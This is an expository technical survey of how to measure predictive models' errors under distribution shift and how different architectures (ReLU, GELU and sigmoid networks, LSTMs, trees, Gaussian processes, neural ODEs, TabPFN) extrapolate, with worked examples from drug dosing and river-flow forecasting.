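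*A suggestion for determining systematic bias when measuring predictive performance* warns that a model can look unbiased while predicting wrongly in certain regions, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean. For example, if a model overdoses thin patients by 20 mg and underdoses the same number of obese patients by 20 mg, the mean error across the two groups is zero. The tester should therefore compute bias separately for each combination of age and body mass index.

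### When outcomes differ between groups

Squared error grows with the scale of the outcome. Suppose younger patients need 160 mg and the model's predictions are off by 16 mg, while older patients need 100 mg and the predictions are off by 15 mg. The RMSE is lower for the older patients (15 mg, compared with 16 mg), although their percentage error is higher (15%, compared with 10%).

Such differences in scale are common. In *Development and evaluation of uncertainty quantifying machine learning models*, Verhaeghe, Dhaese and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict blood concentrations of the antibiotic piperacillin in intensive care patients in Ghent, then tested them on patients in Groningen, where the standard daily dose was 12 grams instead of 16. The median concentration was 81 mg/L in Ghent and 50 mg/L in Groningen. Their best model had an RMSE of about 32 mg/L in Ghent. If its RMSE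 were the same in Groningen, it would show no change in performance, even though the error would have risen from 40% of the median concentration to 64%.

Percentage error removes the scale, but for a positive quantity an underestimate can never exceed 100%, while an overestimate has no limit. *External Evaluation of Population Pharmacokinetic Models of Methotrexate for Model-Informed Precision Dosing* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) tested six published models of a leukaemia drug on 354 blood samples from 51 children. When the models had no earlier measurements from the child, their median signed errors ranged from −33% to +442%, and their mean signed errors from −26% to +781%. A model that predicted zero for every sample would have had a median and mean error of −100%.

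Small true values can inflate these percentage errors. Doctors aim for methotrexate concentrations of tens of micromoles per litre at the end of the infusion, and the hospital kept taking samples until the concentration fell below 0.1. A prediction of 0.5 when the true value is 0.1 counts as an error of +400%, but a prediction of 33 when the true value is 66 counts as only −50%. Discarding the low values would be wrong, because a concentration above 0.1 after 72 hours is a warning of toxicity. Reporting early and late samples separately seems better.

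The MAPE also favors models that underpredict. Imagine patients with identical covariates, half of whom need 100 mg and half 200 mg. Recommending 150 mg for everyone gives a MAPE of 37.5%. Recommending 100 mg gives 25%, even though half the patients then receive half of what they need. One remedy is to average the absolute value of ln(ŷ/y), which is 0.69 both for a dose that is half the right one and for a dose that is double.

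Hydrologists commonly use the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE). It compares the model's squared error with that of a forecast that always gives the mean observed flow. If q_t is the true flow on day t, q̂_t the prediction and q̄ the mean flow over the test period, then

NSE = 1 − Σ(q̂_t − q_t)² / Σ(q_t − q̄)².

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model no better than predicting the mean flow, and negative for a worse one. Suppose the flow on five days is 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 cubic metres per second, and a model is wrong by 3 every day. Its squared errors add up to 45 and the squared deviations of the flow from its mean add up to 5,000, so the NSE is 1 − 45/5,000, or 0.99. In a dry spell with flows of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, the squared deviations add up to only 40, and the same daily error of 3 gives an NSE of −0.13. The NSE falls because the flow varies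 less, even though the model's errors are the same size.

A high NSE that hides a large error is more dangerous. A model that predicts the first four wet days exactly but predicts 70 instead of 100 on the last day still has an NSE of 0.82, even though it underestimates the flood peak by 30%. Hydrologists should therefore also report the error at the peak, although scoring only the days with extreme outcomes has its own problems.

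Measures that agree on the ordinary test may disagree under a shift, so a measure that works well in distribution may not rank models sensibly elsewhere. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) scored saved versions of one network, taken throughout its training, by accuracy and by perplexity, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. In distribution the two measures had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity nearly always meant higher accuracy. Out of distribution, the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities, because the network had become more confident in its wrong answers as well.

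### Bias, inaccuracy and wobble in infusion pumps

Anaesthetists often use a pump that calculates the infusion from a drug model, so that the patient's concentration reaches a chosen target. Researchers test such a pump by taking several blood samples from each patient and comparing the measured concentration C_m with the predicted concentration C_p. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the modified Marsh and Schnider models*, define the performance error of a sample as

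PE = 100·(C_m − C_p)/C_p.

For each patient they then compute:

- the median performance error (MDPE), which measures bias;
- the median absolute performance error (MDAPE), which measures inaccuracy;
- wobble, the median of |PE − MDPE|, which measures how much the error varies within the patient;
- divergence, the slope of |PE| against time.

*General Purpose Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Models for Target-Controlled Infusion of Anaesthetic Drugs* traces these criteria back to the work of Sheiner and Beal.

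Suppose one patient's errors are +10, +20, +20, +30 and +40%, and another's are −40, −20, 0, +20 and +40%. Both have an MDAPE of 20%. The first patient has a bias of 20% and a wobble of 10%, so the anaesthetist could compensate by choosing a lower target. The second has no bias and a wobble of 20%, so changing the target would not help.

This formula divides by the prediction and subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive error means that the model predicted too little. Underprediction, rather than overprediction, can now produce an unlimited error. Other researchers use the same names for different formulas. For example, *Development of an automated closed-loop β-blocker delivery system* divides by the measured value. If the target is 4 and the measurement is 5, the error is 25% when divided by the target and 20% when divided by the measurement, so it is worth checking the denominator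 before comparing figures from two papers.

Pooling can be misleading here too. Lee and colleagues tested the Schnider model, which Meir and colleagues use as their mechanistic baseline, in 24 surgical patients. Its overall bias was 16.6%, within the 10–20% that anaesthetists consider acceptable. But the bias was 6.8% at targets of 2 to 3 micrograms per millilitre and 24.5%, above the acceptable range, at targets of 3.5 to 5. The overall figure therefore depends on how many samples the researchers took at each level.

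Sheiner and Beal add that their measures become unreliable when the reference values are imprecise. The laboratory assay that Lee and colleagues used could be wrong by up to 15%, which may account for some of the Schnider model's 26.9% inaccuracy. A simulated test avoids this problem because the true values are exact.

### Errors in the prediction and errors in the decision

An anaesthetist uses a predicted concentration to choose a dose, and the error in the dose can be much smaller or larger than the error in the concentration. Meir and colleagues train their networks to predict concentrations but score them by the doses chosen from those predictions. If d is the dose chosen with the model and d* is the best dose according to the simulator, the error is 100·|d − d*|/d*.

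Suppose an older patient's peak concentration is 2 micrograms per millilitre for every milligram of propofol per kilogram of body weight, and the target is 2.6. The best dose is then 1.3 mg/kg. If the available doses go up in steps of 0.1 mg/kg, a model that predicts concentrations 3% too high calculates an ideal dose of 1.26 but still selects 1.3, so the dose error is zero. A model that predicts concentrations 25% too high selects 1.0, which is an underdose with a dose error of 23%. The lowest and highest available doses also limit how large the dose error can be.

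The dose error is closer to what matters to the patient, but it discards information. Two models can choose the same dose even though one predicts the concentration over the following minutes much better. The formula also treats an overdose and an underdose of the same size as equally bad, although an overdose may lower blood pressure and an underdose may leave the patient awake. In real patients, researchers can't directly measure the concentration at the drug's site of action in the brain, so they have to validate that part of the model through the drug's visible effects.

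The two kinds of error can rank models differently, as research on self-driving cars shows. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that predict where vehicles will go next. On an ordinary random split, the best network, Wayformer, missed the final position by 2.3 metres, while a simple baseline that used only the vehicle's own past path missed by 10.7 metres. But Wayformer's predicted paths came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path in 6.1% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for the baseline.

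The effect of a shift also depended on the error measure. When the researchers kept the most safety-relevant scenes out of training, the average position error rose by 11% and the collision rate by 26%. When they held out unusual road layouts, mostly long straight corridors, the position error rose by 13% but the collision rate fell by 5%, probably because straight roads offer fewer chances to collide even when predictions are poor.

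### Level and degradation

The level of a model's error in a shifted group is a different matter from its degradation, the growth in error from the in-distribution group. Suppose the shifted cases lie 2 standard deviations farther from the training data:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution error | 5 | 10 |
| Error in the shifted group | 15 | 16 |
| Difference | 10 | 6 |
| Ratio | 3 | 1.6 |
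| Slope per standard deviation | 5 | 3 |

Model B degrades less by all three measures, but model A is still more accurate in both groups, so A is the better choice for these patients. If each model's error kept growing at its current slope, the two would be equally accurate at 2.5 standard deviations, and B would be more accurate beyond that. This prediction is itself an extrapolation, and only a test group at that distance can confirm it.

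Some researchers define robustness purely as low degradation. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), which tests a network for tabular data, uses the relative gap, (shifted − original)/original, which would be 200% for A and 60% for B. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) counts a model as robust even when its results are very poor on both training and test data, as long as they degrade little between the two.

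Navarro and colleagues avoid this by reporting two scores. Their quality score compares a model with the simple baseline, and their stability score compares it with the same model trained and tested on a random split. The two scores ranked the five models in almost opposite orders. The simple baseline was the most stable, even though its final-position error in the shifted groups was 8 to 13 metres, compared with 2 to 6 metres for the others. Navarro and colleagues note that a weak predictor may degrade little because its accuracy was already low.

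Dividing a model's error after a shift by its error before the shift makes models that start with a very small error look especially bad. In Jha's hyperelastic problem, the nearer shift multiplied PCANet's error by about 2,000 and DeepONet's by about 470, yet both ended at about 14%. The increase in percentage points is a better comparison here, and it is almost the same for both models.

A plot of error against distance is more informative than any single number for degradation. For the pendulum, Meir and colleagues plot error against the distance of the applied force from the training forces. Their error axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that the error grows by the same factor with each equal step in distance, and the gap between two lines represents the ratio of their errors.

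A method can also narrow the gap between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases by making the model worse on the familiar ones. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared many models on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and found that methods designed for robustness could narrow the gap but lowered accuracy on familiar cases. The gap was also strongly related to changes in how common each outcome was. A large gap at a new hospital may therefore partly reflect a different death rate.

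### Effective robustness

Models that do better on the ordinary test often do better under a shift too. To measure any robustness beyond that, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. It is a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy expected from its ordinary test result. They tested 204 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on newer collections of similar pictures.

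The procedure starts with a set of standard models. The researcher transforms each accuracy a to logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, and fits a straight line that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. If β(a) is the prediction from this line, converted back to an accuracy, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f)).

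Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 68% for the first and 81% for the second, their effective robustness is +7 and −5 points. The second model is still slightly more accurate under the shift.

A change in training can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy everywhere, so Taori and colleagues also compute relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data that the new training produces. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one set of video frames, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. On average, they were therefore less accurate on those frames than the ordinary versions.

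Most techniques for improving robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, and the main exception was training on larger and more varied data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that changing the size of the training set without changing its distribution affects accuracy but not effective robustness. This fits the argument that data from more patients of the same kind can't establish what happens outside the support of the training data.

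Later work found that the measure can depend heavily on which test counts as in-distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned pictures from the web. The web-trained models looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the order reversed when held-out web pictures were used instead. Each kind of model scored relatively poorly on the test that didn't match its training, which lowered its predicted accuracy under the shift and made its actual accuracy look high by comparison. When Shi and colleagues predicted shifted accuracy from both in-distribution tests together, the average advantage of models trained on the web collection LAION fell from 6.0 points to zero.

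The same problem would arise in the propofol test, because the mechanistic model was fitted to data from different people than the networks were. Three models are also too few to establish a trend, so a tester can't yet say how much of a hybrid's advantage under shift could be predicted from its ordinary accuracy.

The straight-line relation doesn't always hold either. Gardner and colleagues found it in tabular data, but *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a moon-shaped curve when the training data contained a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) combined such a feature with wrong labels in the training data. When few labels were wrong, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher accuracy on shifted data, but when many were wrong, they had lower accuracy on it. The relation stayed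 positive when the researchers stopped training before the networks had memorised the wrong labels. Effective robustness is therefore useful only where the researcher has checked that the line fits.

### Variation between training runs and between patients

A neural network usually starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same data gives two somewhat different models. The patients in a test group are also a sample of those the model might be used on. These two sources of uncertainty need to be accounted for separately.

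In the propofol test, Meir and colleagues repeat the training and evaluation 20 times and report the standard error over the 20 results. A standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of n independent results. In one of their pendulum tests, the standard error is over 5,000 simulated cases, so the error bars reflect variation between cases rather than between repeats of the training and evaluation.

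Suppose the MAPE for a group has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between training runs. The standard error over 20 runs is then 2/√20, or about 0.45 points. If the group contains 100 patients whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error from sampling patients is 15/√100, or 1.5 points. The combined standard error is roughly √(0.45² + 1.5²) = 1.6 points, more than three times the standard error from the runs alone, and further runs would reduce only the 0.45-point component.

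This matters most in the out-of-distribution groups. In the propofol test, the same people make up these groups in all 20 runs, so the standard error doesn't cover the possibility that another sample of older, obese patients would be harder to dose. The mechanistic model needs no training, so its result for a fixed group would be identical in every run. Its standard error would then be zero, but its error for such patients in general would still be uncertain.

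A small standard error over runs also does not mean that every run was good. A hospital would install one trained model, so the standard deviation of 2 points is more relevant to it than the standard error of 0.45. Navarro and colleagues trained each of their models only once per test, so it is hard to know whether small differences between the models would reappear if they were retrained.

Verhaeghe and colleagues had 46 concentrations from Groningen, from only 15 patients. Errors for the same person tend to be similar, so these samples contain less information than samples from 46 separate patients would. If each patient contributes m of the n samples and their errors have a correlation of r, the effective number of samples is about n/(1 + (m − 1)r). With about three samples each and a correlation of 0.5, the 46 samples are equivalent to about 23 independent ones. A simple way to allow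 for this is to bootstrap by patient, which means drawing whole patients at random with replacement, recomputing the error, repeating this a thousand times or more, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap can't make up for kinds of patients who are missing from the sample, though. With 15 patients, a single one with an error of 300% would add 20 points to the group's MAPE, so the result depends on whether the sample happens to include such a person.

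Comparing models on the same patients removes much of the noise. Suppose model A's errors for four patients are 10, 20, 30 and 40%, and model B's are 12, 23, 31 and 44%. The average difference is 2.5 percentage points. If each model had been tested on four different patients, the standard error of the difference would be 9.3 points, too large to tell the models apart. Because both were tested on the same four, the tester can subtract the errors patient by patient, which gives differences of 2, 3, 1 and 4 points and a standard error of 0.65.

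Simulated tests can always run both models on the same patients, but clinical trials may not be able to. Lee and colleagues assigned 24 patients to each of their two propofol models, because a pump can follow only one model at a time. The biases were 16.4% and 16.6%, each with a 95% interval about 7 points wide, so a moderate difference between the models could have gone unnoticed. To compare how much the models degrade, a tester should compute the paired difference between them in each group, then subtract one group's difference from the other's. The result includes the uncertainty of both groups, so a large in-distribution group can't compensate for a tiny extreme one.

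### What to report for each group

Few papers report figures that readers can compare directly. *Advances in pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic modeling for anesthesia, 1987–2024* reviewed 33 studies and found only four that gave bias and inaccuracy in the same form. For a dosing model, a reasonable minimum for every group, including the in-distribution one, would be:

- the number of patients and of measurements, and the median and range of the true outcome;
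- the median signed percentage error, with the formula and its denominator;
- the MdAPE and the MAPE, together with the 90th percentile of the APE or the share of patients whose error exceeds a clinically chosen limit;
- the error in the predicted concentration and, separately, the error in the chosen dose;
- the difference from the in-distribution error, next to the error itself;
- a 95% interval from resampling patients, and the standard deviation between training runs;
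- the paired difference between each two models, with its own interval.

For a river model, the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) and the error at the flood peak would replace the dosing figures. The resampling should draw whole floods or years rather than single days, because neighbouring days resemble each other.

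## What purely learned models predict outside their training data

A purely learned model has no mechanistic equation, so its prediction for an obese 75-year-old depends on how the fitted function continues beyond the training patients. The model's architecture largely determines that continuation, and for several common architectures its general shape is known in advance.

### Straight lines from ReLU networks

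A neural network passes each weighted sum z through a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and a straight line for positive z. With a single covariate x, a network with one layer of such units computes

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ·max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ).

Each unit adds one kink, at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ, and the function is straight between kinks and beyond the outermost ones. If such a network learns x² from examples between −3 and 3, its slope near x = 3 will be about 6, so it predicts roughly 6x − 9 for larger x. The shortfall is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², which is 9 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 81 at x = 12, where the true value is 144.

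Counting kinks shows that a ReLU network eventually becomes straight, but not how quickly. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved how quickly this happens for a two-layer network (one layer of ReLU units and an output layer) that learns by minimising squared error. Their theorem assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights, and learns in infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from similarities to the training cases and is much easier to analyse.

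Take any direction v from the origin and a point tv far along it. The theorem states that for every h > 0, as t grows,

[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β_v,

where β_v is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The remaining difference shrinks at a rate of 1/t. If the covariates are z-scores, the origin is the average training patient, and one direction might be "older and heavier in equal measure". Other directions can have other slopes.

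Real networks have finite width, so Xu and colleagues also trained networks of various depths and widths, with various learning rates and batch sizes. They fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training data, and R² was always above 0.99. The predictions became linear almost immediately beyond the data. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

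Wu and colleagues extended the theorem to ReLU networks with more layers. They also studied polynomial networks, which multiply the outputs of their layers together, and proved that these continue as polynomials instead of straight lines. A polynomial network of degree two can learn a quadratic function exactly, given suitable training points. But far from the training data, a wrong cubic term causes larger errors than a wrong slope.

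### When the straight line is the right one

A ReLU network can extrapolate correctly only if the true function is also nearly straight along each direction from the origin and the network has learned the right slope. Xu and colleagues proved that, for a linear target, the network converges to the true function everywhere, given enough data, if the training support contains a connected region that extends from the origin in every direction, such as a box around the origin. In the same idealised setting, 2d examples are enough for d covariates if one lies on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular axes.

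Their experiments supported this. The error was small when the training inputs covered all directions, and much larger when some inputs had only one sign or when one input never varied. A linear regression could still estimate a single slope for age if every training patient were on the same side of the origin, but a ReLU network can bend at the origin and have a different slope on the other side. Centring the covariates on the training average should therefore help, because it puts training patients on both sides of the origin.

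None of this helps with a relation that changes direction, as propofol clearance does with age. A network trained only on ages where clearance rises would probably predict that it keeps rising.

### Units that level off

Older activation functions flatten at both ends, tanh at −1 and 1 and the sigmoid at 0 and 1. As a covariate moves away from the training data, one unit after another reaches its limit and the prediction levels off. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022) cites earlier work that found that tanh networks tend toward a constant, while ReLU networks diverge to infinity.

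The plateau can be far from the last observed value. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 64 units on x² for x between −3 and 3. Their sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value of x² in training was 9.

They also tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the networks behind current language models. A GELU unit computes z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It grows like a straight line on one side and goes to zero on the other, so one might expect a GELU network to diverge on one side and flatten on the other. But a network usually contains units facing both ways. Two opposite units add up to

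xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x·erf(x/√2),

where erf is the error function, which tends to 1 on the right and −1 on the left. The sum therefore grows like |x| on both sides. In the trained network, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, and the outer slopes were 5.50 and −5.93. Of 15 networks that Rocha and colleagues trained in a further check, 14 diverged on both sides. In the exception, every input weight had ended up positive.

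Periodic activation functions may not help a network extrapolate seasonal data. Belcak and Wattenhofer tested "snake" units, x + sin²(ax), and found that they consistently failed to continue periodic signals, whether or not training could adjust a. In one test, a single snake unit had to learn a snake function with a = 1, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Although the unit could represent the function exactly, only a minority of runs found the right value, and most settled on another value nearby.

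### The ceiling of an LSTM

An LSTM also contains tanh functions. At each time step it turns its memory m_t into a set of hidden values,

h_t = o_t·tanh(m_t),

where the output gate o_t lies between 0 and 1. The memory itself can grow large, but tanh brings it back to between −1 and 1, and multiplying by the gate can only bring it closer to zero. A linear output layer then predicts ŷ = b + Σ wⱼhⱼ. Since each hidden value lies between −1 and 1, no term wⱼhⱼ can exceed |wⱼ|, and therefore

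b − Σ|wⱼ| ≤ ŷ ≤ b + Σ|wⱼ|.

With weights of 3, −2 and 1 and a bias of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.5 and the floor is −5.5. The prediction approaches the ceiling when the three hidden values approach 1, −1 and 1, but can't exceed it however heavy the rain. If the modeller had scaled river flow by subtracting a mean of 50 cubic metres per second and dividing by a standard deviation of 20, the ceiling would be 50 + 6.5 × 20 = 180 cubic metres per second.

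In practice, the ceiling can be much lower because the hidden values don't vary freely. If the first two always rise and fall together, their contributions partly cancel (3h − 2h = h), and the highest possible prediction is 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. The ceiling matters most for floods larger than any in the training record, where hydrologists have measured such limits. Predicting the logarithm of the flow changes the ceiling but doesn't remove it. A limit of 6.5 on the natural-log scale corresponds to a flow of about 665.

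### Trees and Gaussian processes

A decision tree sorts cases into groups by thresholds, such as "age above 52", and predicts the average training outcome in each case's final group. If the highest age threshold is 58, a 75-year-old gets the same prediction as an otherwise identical 59-year-old. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees, so its prediction can never exceed the largest training outcome.

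*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same limit to boosted trees such as XGBoost, but boosted trees sum the outputs of many trees, so their predictions can sometimes go beyond it. For example, if the outcome is 0 for training patients with neither of two risk factors and 10 for those with exactly one, boosted trees that each split on a single factor will predict 20 for a patient with both. Their predictions still become constant as any one covariate moves farther outside its training range.

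A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean, often the average training outcome, and adjusts it using nearby training cases. With the common squared-exponential kernel, the similarity of two cases at distance r is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. At a distance of 3ℓ the similarity is about 0.01, so the training cases have little effect and the prediction returns to the prior mean. Other kernels extrapolate differently; a linear kernel, for instance, continues a straight line.

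The table shows how much these defaults differ for models trained on x² between −3 and 3. The GELU and sigmoid figures come from the networks of Rocha and colleagues, and the rest follow from the reasoning above.

| Model | Prediction at x = 200 (true value 40,000) |
|---|---|
| ReLU network | about 1,190 |
| GELU network | about 1,100 |
| Sigmoid network | 20 to 23 |
| Random forest | at most 9 |
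| Gaussian process, squared-exponential kernel, centred on the training average | about 3 |

### Drift toward the best constant guess

Large image and text networks often behave in yet another way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, the predictions tend to move toward one constant. This is roughly the best guess that a model could make without seeing the input at all:

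f* = the value f that minimises (1/N)·Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where L is the training loss. For squared error, f* is the average training outcome. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with three loss functions. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. In general, the easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the predictions were to f*.

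They attribute this to the weights in each layer responding mainly to a small number of patterns found in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. In the trained networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to f*.

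Predictions did not always move toward f*. When the researchers altered images to mislead a digit classifier, its predictions moved away from f*. The predictions of a network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted toward f* when the pictures were blurred, but rose when they contained speckled noise, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles.

The drift is compatible with the straight-line theorem because the two results concern different kinds of change. The theorem describes inputs that move outward without limit in a single direction. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the output, so moving outward in one direction can't make the signal fade. A rotated digit or a blurred face is a different pattern rather than a larger version of a familiar one, and its signal can fade. Rocha and colleagues add that some networks can't diverge because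 their outputs have fixed limits, as probabilities do, or because normalisation layers keep the internal signals to a standard size. But Kang and colleagues saw similar fading with and without normalisation, so the kind of input probably matters more.

The straight-line theorem is the better guide to how a dosing network extrapolates if the network has a few numerical covariates, an unlimited output and no normalisation. Drift is more likely in a network that reads scans or clinical notes.

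Neither drifting to the training average nor diverging is safe by default. If the training patients need 160 mg on average and older patients need 100 mg, a model that drifts to the training average overdoses the older patients by 60%. Rocha and colleagues point out that this error can be more dangerous than a diverging prediction, because a mid-range number looks plausible.

Kang and colleagues show that a designer can sometimes make a network's default response to unfamiliar inputs cautious. They trained a network to predict the rewards for classifying an image, which were +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift towards the average rewards will abstain. As the images became less familiar, the network abstained more often,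 and it received more reward than a standard classifier, which almost never abstained.

### Having the right function and finding it

Rocha and colleagues distinguish two conditions for exact extrapolation. The architecture must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the training data must determine which of the functions it can represent is the true one. A ReLU network can represent |x|, and one they trained on an interval that included the corner at zero extrapolated with almost no error. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but training data from three teeth contain no information about the other 47.

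More data of the same kind helps only with the second condition. In one of their tests, networks of fixed width were trained to fit x² with between 5 and 150 points. As the number of points grew, the error inside the training range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the kinks to better places, and the learned function was still a straight line outside the training range.

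They conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that produced the data. This seems right if the model must give exact answers at any distance from the training data. But a dosing model needs only a tolerable error over a limited range of ages, which an inexact function may achieve. In their test, the GELU network followed x² more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks out to x = 6, even though its form was also wrong.

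They tested models on a chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. For 56.3% of the distant test points, the training data fully determined the answer for a model that had found the exact rule. Ensembles of networks gave wrong predictions with high confidence at these points, while uncertainty scores based on distance ranked the same points as the most uncertain. A large distance from the training data is therefore a reason to distrust a flexible model's prediction, but it doesn't show that the data leave the answer undetermined.

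### How errors build up in a neural ODE

Because a neural ODE's solver adds up learned rates of change, errors in the rate also add up. Let δ be a constant error in the rate and E the resulting error in the concentration. What happens to E depends on the system:

- If the rate doesn't depend on the concentration, E = δT after time T.
- If the drug is eliminated at rate kC, elimination also removes part of the error, and E = δ(1 − e^(−kT))/k.
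- If the quantity grows at rate kC, as a population of bacteria might, the error grows with it, and E = δ(e^(kT) − 1)/k.

With δ = 0.01, k = 0.1 and T = 50, the errors are 0.5, 0.10 and 14.7. Outside the training data, δ usually varies. An early error can move the predicted path into states that the training data never covered, where the learned rate is even less accurate.

The structure of the neural ODE that Bräm and colleagues trained on a dose of 1 suggests how it could predict negative concentrations at a dose of 20. It adds a network for concentration to a network for time, and multiplies the second by the initial concentration d/V:

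dC/dt = f₁(C) + (d/V)·f₂(t).

Data from one dose determine only the sum of the two terms along one curve. In the example, V is 2 and the true elimination rate is 0.1C. If training produces f₁(C) = 0.01 and f₂(t) = −0.02 − 0.1e^(−0.1t), the two constants cancel at a dose of 1, where d/V is 0.5, and the fit is perfect. At a dose of 20, d/V is 10 and the constants add up to −0.19. The predicted concentration is 10e^(−0.1t) − 0.19t, which falls below zero before t = 14.

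A second training dose would expose this error, because the constants cancel at only one dose. This is consistent with the good results Bräm and colleagues got after training on doses of 1 and 50. They also restricted the weights of the time network so that its output settles to a constant, and recommended plotting the learned rate against concentration to check whether it looks realistic.

A plot of the learned rate can show errors that a close fit hides. With only five measurements, a neural ODE had a mean squared error of 0.00001, compared with 0.0008 for the correct equation, because it had fitted the noise. Its learned rate was far from the true rate, which is a straight line. Training on several measurements at each time point largely corrected this.

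Training on a lower and a higher dose avoids extrapolation without solving it, which is sensible where a trial can include a higher dose. But the models had no patient covariates, so the work doesn't show how a neural ODE would perform on patients older or heavier than those it was trained on. The equivalent remedy would be to recruit some of those patients.

### Pretrained models for tables

TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. The user supplies a table of training cases and some new rows, and the model predicts the missing outcomes without further training. This broad pretraining might help it extrapolate.

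*From Tables to Time* (2025) applied version 2 to forecasting and found that when a trend continues beyond the range of the observed outcomes, the model's predictions stay within or close to that range. The paper attributes this to the pretraining, which splits each synthetic table at random into known and unknown rows, so the unknown outcomes usually lie within the range of the known ones.

In *TabPFN*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave the TabPFN model 11 or 31 noisy points from simple functions between −1 and 1 and had it predict out to ±4.5. Its predictions stayed near the last observed outcome, whereas those of a Gaussian process quickly returned to zero, its prior mean. But TabPFN indicated its uncertainty better. With 31 points from a straight line, its 95% prediction intervals contained 98% of new outcomes outside the training range, compared with 72% for the Gaussian process.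 TabPFN's intervals were about 5.9 units wide outside the range and 0.4 inside it. For a quadratic function, coverage was only 68% for TabPFN and 8% for the Gaussian process.

Version 2.5 does somewhat better. Cheng and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems into tables, trained models on the rows with the smallest answers, and tested them on the rows with the largest. With 102 training rows per problem, version 2.5 had a median R² of 0.76, compared with −1.34 for version 2 and −1.67 for a baseline that always predicts the largest training answer. Nearly all the test answers were above the training range, so version 2.5 must often have predicted answers above that range.

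The model's predictions followed the trend but were rarely exact. After rounding to whole numbers, 39.5% were correct on a random split and 7.8% on the largest answers. With sixteen times as many training rows, the first figure rose by 22.5 percentage points and the second by only 0.4. A program that searches for short formulas got 76.1% of the largest answers right from the same rows, so the rows contained enough information to predict them. Most of these problems have short formulas, which favored the program, and on harder competition problems it got only 15.7% right. The test on the largest answers shifted the outcomes more than the covariates. In 82.3% of its rows, every main input was within its training range.

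Tests on real data cover newer versions but provide less evidence about extrapolation. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained models, up to TabPFN version 3, on loan repayment, voter turnout and lead in children's blood. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, generally fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under the shift. Models that did better on the ordinary test also tended to do better on the shifted one, with no sign of additional robustness. This measure can miss predictions that are too low for everyone, the error that levelling off would cause.

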